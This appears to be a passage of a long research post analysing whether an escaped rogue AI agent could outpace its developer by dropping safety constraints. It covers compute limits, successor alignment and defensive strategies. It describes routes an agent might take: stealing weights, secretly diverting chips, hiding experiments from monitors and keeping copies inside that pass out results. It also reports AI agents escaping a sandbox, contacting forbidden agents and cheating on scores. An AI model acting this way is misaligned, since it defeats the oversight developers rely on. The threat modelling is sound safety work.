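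Kokotajlo also listed advantages specific to AI. Alpha still has its own copy of Alice, which might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. Perhaps no amount of money could make that copy work fully for Alpha, or perhaps the necessary safeguards would slow Alpha too much. In that case, t includes the loss from researchers that secretly side with the rogue agent, as well as the loss the developer chose. This hidden loss could be far larger than anything the developer would knowingly accept. If every AI researcher in an automated pipeline withheld its best work, even a t of 99 per cent would not be absurd.

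The two sides also need different things to win. Alice could try to increase Alpha's alignment tax by neutralising important safety researchers or breaking strong encryption. Alice could also cause a global catastrophe that wiped out most of everyone's resources. Kokotajlo acknowledged that Alpha has advantages too, including more money and a better chance of persuading a government to use physical force.

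Given these objections, the model can compare how fast two sides improve their AI, but not how well either can attack the other. An agent at 12 per cent of the pipeline's research speed may be extremely dangerous if it is already good enough at hacking, but it would be almost as dangerous at 10 per cent. The case for worrying about such an agent therefore doesn't depend much on what its developer gives up for safety.

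### Copying the pipeline's later advances

The break-even point assumes that the agent has to make every improvement itself after it leaves. If it can copy the pipeline's new technology as that technology appears, the comparison between s and 1 − t no longer determines who is ahead.

Suppose the agent copies everything three months late. With p at 0.5, a 30 per cent tax and a four-month doubling time at full resources, the pipeline's technology improves by a factor of about 1.5 in three months. The agent stays behind by only that factor, even if it does no research of its own. With a one-year delay, the factor is about 5.7. The gap now depends on the delay in copying, and a small agent can keep up as well as a large one if it has enough computers to use what it copies.

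If the agent can copy the pipeline's advances immediately, any useful research it does itself puts it ahead, even with no alignment tax. With 1 per cent of the resources, it produces 0.3 doublings a year at full efficiency. If none of that work duplicated the pipeline's, and the pipeline couldn't copy any of it, the agent would lead by about 23 per cent after a year. The lead would be smaller in practice, since both sides would often have the same idea.

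Copying also makes excluded methods more useful to a small agent. Without copying, an agent with 1 per cent of the resources needs a method that speeds up research tenfold. But suppose it can steal each new model and improve it by a fifth with a form of extra training that needs few resources but that the developer forbids. It can then stay a fifth ahead without matching the research that produced the model.

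The agent can copy more from stolen weights than from a published paper, because the weights are a finished model, while the paper describes a method that the agent may lack the computers to use. Because the pipeline will keep improving, the agent also needs continuing access, for example through repeated break-ins or through copies of itself that still work for the developer and pass results out. In OpenAI's security tests, agents found ways to send messages to others they were not supposed to contact, so it is at least conceivable that such copies could pass results out.

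Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the common view that trade and technology theft will keep other AI projects only slightly behind the leader. On that view, no project gains a decisive advantage, because coalitions of the others will act to counterbalance the leader. The same copying could keep a rogue agent close behind its former developer, and would keep other developers close to the agent if it took the lead.

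The developer can also copy the agent's methods. If it learns that the agent has found a better training method, it can use that method on a hundred times as many computers, as long as its safety rules allow it. If the rules forbid the method, the developer must either change them or let the agent keep the advantage.

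## What would a rogue agent lose, and what safety work would it still need?

An agent that escapes from its developer's data centres keeps what it has learned, but it loses the chips, staff and income that supported its research. It has to make up for those losses before it gains anything from dropping the developer's safety rules. It may also have to do some safety work, because the successors it builds could have goals it doesn't share.

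### Why AI research needs experiments

Researchers can rarely tell from reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. They need chips to train one model with it and another without it, so they can compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its products. They count the rest, which went to training that didn't directly affect a released model, as experiments.

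Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Most of the time went on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

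A rogue agent would start from a similar position, since its former developer would already have found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents in research to robots that help pick apples, and notes that several observers think the agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

The agent also needs chips to run itself. Every copy that reads code or plans an experiment uses computing power that could have run experiments. A developer faces the same tradeoff but has far more chips.

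### Can more thinking replace more chips?

If better thinking can replace experiments, an AI system could improve quickly without any new hardware. Economists describe this kind of replacement with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of thinking, each equal to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily computing power and thinking can replace each other. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits Y, so Y can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times K however much thinking the researchers add.

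Epoch AI had argued that this limit might be low. It used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would cap AI progress at roughly six times its present speed even with unlimited superhuman researchers. Forethought thought a cap below ten times was implausible, and put ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. The cap would be 32 times the present speed if ρ were −0.2, and there would be no cap if ρ were 0.

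Forethought's best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest models grew and the number of experiments close to their size that the world could run fell considerably. This weakens the objection that only experiments of that size matter.

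Forethought also points out that factory data describe the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers would become cleverer and faster as well. Factory studies also typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could increase the amount of thinking a thousandfold. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of −0.4, but weaker reasons to believe a particular higher one. Forethought's view of the maximum speed rests largely on its own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers.

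Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can replace people with computing. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company can easily make this replacement, it should respond to the price change by buying much more computing per employee.

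In their basic model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58 per cent rise in computing per employee. This figure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other well enough that no fixed cap applies.

The other model, which counted experiments near the size of the largest AI models, gave an estimate of −0.10. That value is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

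For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the result badly wrong. The 90 per cent estimate for OpenAI suggests a very different ratio, although it may be based on a different division between research and training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect their estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

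Later work hasn't settled the matter. Chan and colleagues report returns of 1.2 to 1.9, where anything above 1 means that progress accelerates after full automation, but these figures exclude computing limits. According to an EA Forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), the returns fall roughly threefold, to below 1, if computing accounts for about two thirds of research input. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed, because it's unclear whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

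In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill list several possible bottlenecks, find overwhelming evidence for none of them, and conclude that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

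### What a small share of the chips allows

These forecasts concern a developer with all its hardware. Suppose the developer has 200,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and a rogue agent obtains 1,000. The cap in Forethought's formula is proportional to computing power, so the agent's cap would be 0.5 per cent of the developer's.

| ρ | Developer's maximum speed, as a multiple of its speed today | Maximum for an agent with 0.5% of the computing |
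|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 0.03 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 0.16 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 5 |

At −0.2, an agent with unlimited intelligence and 1,000 chips would progress at about a sixth of the developer's current speed. At −0.1, it could progress at five times the developer's current speed, which would be alarming in itself, though the developer's own limit would be 200 times the agent's. A real agent would fall short of these limits because the formula assumes that its thinking uses no compute.

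The dispute over ρ therefore matters a great deal for how dangerous a small agent could become, but much less for who is ahead. An agent with 0.5 per cent of both the computing for experiments and the thinking has 0.5 per cent of the combined research input, whatever the value of ρ. The break-even condition from the earlier model still applies, and with p at 0.5 the agent works at about 7 per cent of the speed of a pipeline with no safety burden.

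But ρ does affect which safety rules an agent would gain most from escaping. Suppose that ρ = −0.2 and that automation has given the pipeline 1,000 times as much thinking as today, with no extra chips for experiments. Doubling the thinking again would raise the pipeline's speed by only 14 per cent. A safety rule that wasted half of the thinking would slow the pipeline by about 14 per cent, so an agent would gain little by dropping it. A rule that halved the number of experiments would slow the pipeline far more. If the sceptics are right about computing, monitoring what AI researchers think and write would therefore slow research only a little, while holding back large training runs would slow it a lot.

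A small agent would find it harder to train a successor than to come up with ideas for one. A training run that occupied all 200,000 chips for three months would take 50 years on 1,000 chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to between a third and a tenth of its previous level each year. After roughly five years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one, 1,000 chips could produce the same result in three months, but by then the developer would have more capable models.

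The agent could instead experiment on small models, which need fewer chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, an experiment's relevance depends on its size compared with the model that researchers want to build, so an agent building models 200 times smaller could run as many relevant experiments as the pipeline. It would learn how to build good small models. But one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that algorithms for initial training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of 3.4 and almost 16, so most of the gains from algorithmic research seem to go to whoever has the big cluster.

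This makes further training of a stolen model the more realistic route. Chan and colleagues mention repeated improvements to the same model as a way to avoid long training runs, though they say it's unclear how far this can go.

### Staff, customers and feedback

The condition Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three effects must exceed 1. These are the effect of research effort on algorithms, of algorithms on AI capability, and of AI capability on research effort. They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. For the second they use 6.5, from the relation between computing and scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third must then exceed 1/6.5, which gives their 15 per cent threshold.

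Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent per point, based on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive after the models had gained 16 points. A rise of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true effect may be smaller still.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of chips, so feedback that is strong enough for the developer could in principle be strong enough for a small agent, though the agent would start at a lower speed. But each part of the loop may be weaker outside the company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that amplification depends partly on how well improvements carry over into successor systems and on how long each development cycle takes. An agent that discovers a better training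 method but lacks the resources to train with it can't use the discovery to build a better successor.

A rogue agent would also have to manage without the developer's staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that all contribute to the result and can't easily replace one another. Only people can do some of these tasks, but that share shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Under this model, an agent with nobody to do the remaining human tasks would produce no research, however good it was at the others. In practice it would do those tasks badly or hire people under a false name, but it has a strong reason to wait until AI can do all of them.

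Revenue creates another loop, because more capable AI earns a developer more money to spend on chips and data that improve the AI further. A rogue agent can't openly sell to ordinary customers. If it sold its weights to a rival company, as Xu and Shulman imagined, the buyer would have the same technology. If the developer's cluster kept pace with the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI chips, the agent's 1,000 chips would fall from 0.5 per cent of the cluster's size to 0.15 per cent in a year.

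### How an agent might survive outside

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers how rogue agents might support themselves. In its scenario, agents earn money, often illegally, spend it on computing power, and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, if they are sufficiently capable. This finding is about what might be possible, and it concerns survival and growth in numbers more than success in AI research.

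Renting chips would be expensive, but not absurdly so. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 accelerators would cost about $17.5 million a year. A tenth of the developer's cluster, or 20,000 chips, would cost about $350 million a year. The agent would probably also have to spread its chips over many places to avoid attention. Separate machines can run separate copies of the agent well, but training one large model across them is slower because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

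AI systems have become much better at the skills needed for self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings, and the institute cautioned that success there doesn't mean a model could replicate under real conditions, where it would also have to keep running while people tried to shut it down. The later Hugging Face break-in happened under real conditions, but it didn't show that agents could keep control of thousands of chips for months.

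Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might form persistent, hard-to-contain networks outside their operators' infrastructure. Such a network could do great damage without ever competing in AI research. The estimates for the 0.5 per cent share do not reduce this concern. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that, once AI reaches the level of expert researchers, one developer's chips could run two million of them. Half a per cent of those chips could then run 10,000, as many researchers as a large AI company employs, though they would have few experiments to work on.

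### An agent that stays inside

An agent that keeps working in its developer's data centres loses very little of this. It still has access to large experiments, human help and each new model. If it secretly diverted 1 per cent of the 200,000 chips, it would have 2,000 for its own use, twice as many as the outside agent with 1,000.

A rogue agent may not need to divert any resources. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, could "poison" the development of their successors. Such an agent would leave the research and its funding to the developer and try only to influence the next model's goals. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic likewise expects securing and monitoring AI systems to matter more once they can fully build their own successors.

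But an agent that stays inside the developer's systems is still under the developer's constraints. Monitors check its actions, and it has to disguise its experiments as ordinary work. The objection to Drexler holds only if an agent escapes the constraints and keeps enough computing power to benefit. These conditions conflict because an agent that leaves loses almost all its resources. It could meet both if the developer's monitoring failed, or if a company or government hosted it. In the first case, the problem is that the developer's safety rules are too weak, which is a different objection from the one about an alignment tax.

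### Would an agent want a better successor?

If a rogue agent has goals of its own, it has a reason to care what its successor will do, and so a reason to do some of the safety work that this report has so far assumed it skips. The law professor Peter Salib used this point in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) to question the idea of runaway self-improvement itself.

People worry about building an AI system more capable than themselves because they may fail to give it the right goals and then be unable to stop it. Salib argues that an AI system considering a more capable successor faces the same danger. If nobody knows how to align a more capable system, the AI doesn't either, and a successor with other goals could push it aside. An AI that can improve itself should also be able to notice this risk, so it may put off improving itself until it knows how to give a successor its own goals.

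How much weight this carries depends on how well the agent is doing already. Let u be the value, by the agent's own standards, of carrying on without a successor, and v the value of having a successor that shares its goals. Suppose that a successor with different goals is worth nothing to it. If q is the chance that the successor shares the agent's goals, building one is the better choice when

q > u/v.

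An agent with a 50 per cent chance of achieving its goals alone, and an 80 per cent chance with a loyal successor, should build the successor only if it is at least 62.5 per cent sure the successor will be loyal. An agent that people are hunting might have a 2 per cent chance alone and a 40 per cent chance with a loyal successor, so it should build one if it is more than 5 per cent sure of its loyalty. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for a secure agent and weakest for a desperate one. A newly escaped agent with 1,000 stolen chips is probably closer to desperate.

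The risk also builds up over generations. If each new system has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, and later systems never repair an earlier mistake, the tenth has about a 60 per cent chance of keeping the original goals. That chance rises to 90 per cent if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and falls to 35 per cent if each step is 90 per cent reliable. An agent that wants to make rapid progress through many successors must therefore pass on its goals very reliably at each step.

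In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers fully automated alignment research nearly a contradiction in terms. Once human developers start a process that improves itself without them, their last alignment work is creating the AI that does the rest of that work, and everything afterwards depends on whether they succeed. Similarly, a rogue agent has only one chance to get its successor's goals right if that successor will build further systems faster than the agent can follow.

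Conitzer also suggests that a greatly improved AI might be a stronger version of today's systems, or might act in the physical world on a large scale while still reasoning in ways people can follow. Or it might understand the world in terms people can't grasp, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. An agent would be equally unable to understand a successor that far beyond it.

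Conitzer then analyses whether to start recursive self-improvement when another player faces the same decision. Whoever starts gains 1, and each player suffers damage r. In one version, a second process adds no risk, because such processes are either all disastrous or all harmless. If r is 1.5, a player who starts first gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from neither player starting. But once the other player has started, holding back gives −1.5 and joining in gives −0.5. Conitzer compares this with two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither should light candles, but if one already has, the other can't save the house by abstaining.

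His players are companies or countries. A rogue agent and its former developer could be in a similar position, since the developer's next model may be able to find and stop the agent. An agent that would have held back without that threat may then decide it has little to lose by building a successor. Salib's argument is therefore least reassuring when the developer is building new models quickly.

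### Can an agent check what it has built?

A careful agent would need some way to tell whether its successor had the right goals. Research on self-training suggests that AI systems are worst at checking this kind of thing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found throughout that a system can improve reliably only if it has a reliable signal of what counts as better. Self-training works in programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof can settle the answer, and degrades where answers can't be checked.

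Chen and colleagues rank the signals, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's own opinion of its work at the bottom. A system that relies on weak signals may reinforce its existing mistakes, lose variety in its outputs, or learn to please the judge instead of doing the task better. They describe a study of literary translation in which models revising drafts mainly made the style more fluent and closer to their own habits, and corrected errors less consistently.

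A proof checker can't verify that a successor shares the agent's goals. The agent can watch how the successor behaves, but the successor might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. If the agent relies on its own judgement instead, it is using the weakest kind of signal in the ranking on the question where a mistake would do it the most harm.

Goals can also shift by accident. Conitzer cites work by Yong and Bach (2026) in which models reasoned their way out of their safety training after further training on harmless reasoning problems. This suggests that if a rogue agent trained a successor only to reason better, the successor might lose other dispositions too, including the ones the agent cares about. The drift that Sahoo and colleagues measured in a small model is further evidence of this risk.

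Some evidence suggests that AI could do part of this work itself. Chan and colleagues cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (2026), by Wen and colleagues, as a case in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. Weak-to-strong supervision means using a weaker model to train a stronger one without limiting the stronger model's abilities, and the agent would face a very similar problem with its successor. But this research can move quickly partly because the experimenters have the right answers and can score each attempt, whereas the agent would have no such answers for its successor's goals.

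### Two parts of the alignment tax

Part of the pipeline's alignment tax is therefore work that any builder, whether a company or a rogue agent, would need to do to make its systems behave as it intended. The rest keeps people in control or protects third parties, and an agent with no interest in either can drop it. Many safety measures combine both kinds of work.

| Safety measure | What a careful agent would still need | What it could drop |
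|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checks on whether its copies and successors are cheating or failing | Alerts to human staff, and pauses while they investigate |
| Tests before a model is put to use | Evidence that the successor works and shares its goals | Approval by people, and their power to veto |
| Readable reasoning | Some way to see what the successor is planning | The requirement that people can read it |
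| Isolation during training | Protection for its own few machines | Protection for outside companies |
| Refusal training and filtered data | Very little | Nearly all of it |

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous evaluation as one of the five parts of any self-improving system, because improvement may not stay stable without it. The paper describes how to make such systems work, not how to keep them under human control, so even a developer with no interest in safety would run this evaluation.

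The division changes the break-even point. Let c be the share of research input that goes to costs any careful builder would pay, and h the share that serves only human control. The pipeline has 1 − c − h left for research. An agent with resources s, paying c at the same rate, has s(1 − c). If both start from the same technology, the agent is faster only if

s > 1 − h/(1 − c).

Suppose that the pipeline's tax is 30 per cent of its resources. If all of it served human control, the agent would need more than 70 per cent of the pipeline's resources to outpace it. If 20 points went to work the agent would also have to do and only 10 served human control, the agent would need more than 87.5 per cent. No developer has published figures that separate the two, and separating them would be hard because one monitor may catch both bugs and escape attempts.

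Safety work that both sides need may also slow a small agent more, because some tests take about the same amount of computing whoever runs them. If testing a successor occupied 500 chips throughout its development, a developer with 200,000 chips would lose 0.25 per cent of its research capacity, while an agent with 1,000 would lose half. With p at 0.5 and a 30 per cent tax on the pipeline, these tests would cut the agent's relative speed from about 8.5 per cent to 6 per cent. It would reach 7 per cent if neither side did any safety work, so the agent would lose more from its own tests than it gained from the pipeline's tax.

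### Reckless agents and trusted copies

An agent might skip all of this safety work, and so avoid both parts of the tax. It may care only about the near future, fail to recognise the risk, or want more capable AI for its own sake, whatever that AI goes on to do. If many rogue agents existed and a few were reckless, those few would build successors sooner, and caution among the rest would do little to slow them.

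A successor that drifted from the agent's original goals would be bad for those goals, but that wouldn't help people, because the drift wouldn't bring the successor closer to human goals. Salib's argument gives a reason why an agent might hold back from improving itself, but it doesn't protect people from an agent that goes ahead.

The checks that reveal disloyalty also reveal ordinary failures, such as a model that has learned to fool its scoring program. A rogue agent that skips them may waste months of scarce computing on a successor that only appears to be better. The loss would be smallest in mathematics and in programming, which makes up much of AI research, because reliable tests in those fields are easy to run.

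A more cautious agent could copy itself instead of building a successor. An exact copy has the same weights and starts with the same dispositions, so the agent would have little alignment work to do before trusting it. Human developers lack this advantage because they can't copy their own values into a machine. If the agent did build a successor, it could use copies of itself to judge the successor's behaviour instead of having to write down everything it wants.

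A rogue agent couldn't fully trust copies of itself. If its goal is to keep itself running, each copy may interpret "itself" differently, and two copies that need the same chips become rivals. Their experiences will also diverge. But most goals about the outside world, such as building or preventing something, would carry over to copies with little trouble.

The larger difficulty is that copies add thinking, which the compute sceptics consider the least useful input, without adding capability. Each copy also needs chips to run on, which the agent lacks. It would have the same problem if it cooperated with copies still working inside the pipeline, except that the developer would pay for their chips.

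As a middle option between copying itself and building a successor, the agent could leave its weights alone and improve what surrounds them. Chen and colleagues call this the harness: the instructions, tools, stored notes and programs that turn a model into an agent. Changes to the harness accumulate, and the agent can read and reverse them, which it can't easily do with changes to billions of weights. The harness is therefore what a careful agent can improve with the fewest resources. A developer can improve its own systems in the same way and can run more experiments to find out which changes work.

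## Can a pipeline keep its constraints and leave little to gain?

A developer that wants to keep its safety rules can try to reduce how much they hold back its work, or look for a safe way to get the benefits they rule out. It can also help prepare the world for an agent that does get ahead. In 2026 some people in the industry proposed that all developers slow down together. This would give them more time for this work but would keep all of them below what the technology allows.

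### Making safety cheaper

Safety work may take fewer of a developer's resources if AI systems do it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems can mitigate ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants.

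For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and use it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. On each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

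A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. On all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. The paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The difference in cost is less doubtful, since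 an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher was paid $150 an hour.

Anthropic also says that the agents' fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. The capability check covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and it could miss a drop of 11 points or so. Instruction-following fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error. But if the methods had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. (They weren't fully independent, since the tests used the same prompts and some of the target models were the same.)

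The check included no programming or long research tasks. An AI doing research will waste experiments if it misses more of its instructions, so a method could save a developer's staff a lot of time and still slow the developer's research.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model somewhat more capable than itself. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. If that result holds for newer models, a developer could shorten the delay between training a model and putting it to work.

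A rogue agent could use the same methods, though. Safety work that any careful builder would do slows both sides, so making it more efficient helps both. In the earlier example, the pipeline's 30 per cent tax consisted of 20 points for this shared work and 10 for human control, and the agent needed 87.5 per cent of the pipeline's resources to outpace it. Halving the shared part would raise that threshold only to 88.9 per cent. Halving the human-control part would raise it to 93.75 per cent, even though this cuts the pipeline's tax by 5 points instead of 10. Training against deception is mostly shared work, because a rogue agent wouldn't want its successor to deceive it either.

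To reduce human control, a developer would have to monitor its models less, and it would need good reason to trust them first. High audit scores aren't enough, because Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as that behind its models' hacking incidents. Automated safety researchers also need monitoring. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caught their agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by training the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

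They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Half-hour experiments let an agent try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. If capability research keeps getting quicker feedback than alignment research, the alignment tax could grow even while automated researchers do most of the safety work.

### Trying forbidden methods under guard

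Reducing the resources that safety work takes doesn't remove the advantage a rogue agent could gain from a method the developer has banned. To address this, Drexler proposed using risky AI systems to build safe ones. He assumed that researchers were about to create opaque, self-improving systems with unknown goals and couldn't divide general intelligence into safer parts, but had kept copies of earlier, harmless versions.

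Starting from those copies, the researchers repeat the development with different training data and objectives, and make the resulting systems compete to produce a "learning kernel". This is a compact system that can learn many different tasks once it has data and computers. Drexler's examples run from translation to spacecraft design. Among the kernels that can learn all the tasks well enough, the researchers keep the one with the lowest value of

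bits needed to describe the kernel + w × resources needed to expand it,

where w is small, so that brevity counts most.

A system can learn to play Go very well without knowing that it is playing a game, and it can pick up anything else it needs from later training. Because facts take up bits, pressure to keep the system's description short should remove geography, history and nearly all other knowledge of the world, and with it any basis for a plan against people. The developer trains the kernel for ordinary work and never applies the risky systems to the outside world.

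If this works, the developer can benefit from an otherwise excluded method by spending a share of its computing power on guarded experiments, so an agent with few computers no longer has the method to itself. But it works only where the developer can separate the benefit from the danger. For example, a developer could shut down a forbidden search program once it had found a better training algorithm. The developer can't make that separation with opaque reasoning, because the finished model has to reason opaquely for anyone to benefit.

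The penalty on length is also better at removing an encyclopaedia than at removing a short instruction, so an untrusted system might hide a few harmful lines in the kernel it produces. Drexler relies on competition between diverse systems to prevent them from colluding to do this. The guards on experiments must also hold, and OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox in July 2026.

Even a successful programme produces results worth stealing. Suppose a developer with 200,000 chips wants to test 50 banned methods, and each test takes 1,000 chips for a week. The developer can finish all 50 in a week with a quarter of its chips. A rogue agent with 1,000 chips would need almost a year, unless it could read the developer's results. The most valuable result for the agent would be the list of methods that worked but the developer still thought too dangerous to use.

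Developers can restrict who sees such a list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers show that even the strongest governments couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. The company also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. By November it had begun requiring clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

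These measures protect weights better than ideas. A large model's weights take a long time to copy, but a training trick may fit into one sentence, and an agent that ran the experiment already knows the result. Drexler's controlled retention would help, because a system that returns to a saved state after each experiment can't carry the results away in its memory, though it would also lose some learning.

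### Preparing defences first

Drexler also argued that even if a very capable hostile agent existed, it would not necessarily take over. He distinguished "supercapabilities", which are abilities enormously beyond those of today, from "superpowers". Bostrom had defined a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. An AI system that hacks far better than any person has a supercapability, but it has a superpower only if the defenders lack AI systems of similar quality.

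This approach leaves the alignment tax unchanged, whatever its form, and tries to limit what an agent can do with the advantage it gains by avoiding the tax. It needs a lot of preparation. Drexler wanted AI systems to play attackers and defenders against each other in simulations that favour the attackers, while the defenders have far greater resources. Security services would then put the successful defences in place before anyone needed them. They would also watch physical equipment closely enough to know the most any untrusted actor could do with it, and step in when that became threatening.

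He had reasons to think this possible. He expected highly capable services to exist before hostile agents did, and the world's total AI capacity to exceed that of any single system. He also thought societies would commit enormous resources to their own security, and noted that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. (Such a proof doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.)

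Drexler knew that the conditions are demanding. He called his account an abstract sketch and set aside the "thorny" questions of what people would perceive, prefer and do. One of his headings refers to "unopposed preparation". The simulations would have to cover nearly everything that technology makes physically possible, at least as designs. He also accepted that automated research could quickly put the leader far ahead of the runner-up, in which case others may not have comparable AI systems when they need them.

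Time already looks short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). His forecast is only a judgement, but a government would struggle to write a procurement contract in that time, and rebuilding a country's defences would take longer.

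Defenders can work faster with AI, at least on systems they own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work in the autumn of 2026 and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This supports Drexler's hope that capable AI can strengthen defence. But 18,000 is also a lot of issues for a company that worries about security more than most. Thousands of other organisations would have to do the same work, and many lack both the staff and the access to advanced models.

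Unity may be harder to get than time. Somebody has to inspect the data centres and laboratories of rival governments to know what every untrusted actor could do. Drexler hoped for impartial, purely defensive security services, but he acknowledged that today's defences often depend on the threat of attack. A country that sees its neighbour building defences may reasonably suspect that the neighbour is planning an attack, and build weapons in response.

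The pipeline's own constraints can also weaken the defenders. If developers stop at a capability ceiling and a rogue agent passes it, the defenders have many more copies of a worse system. Those copies may be enough to guard chips or trace payments, but they may not be enough against a kind of attack they can't recognise.

### From a lone pause to a common slowdown

A developer that stops alone may lose its place to less careful rivals. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, explaining that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told TIME that unilateral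 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

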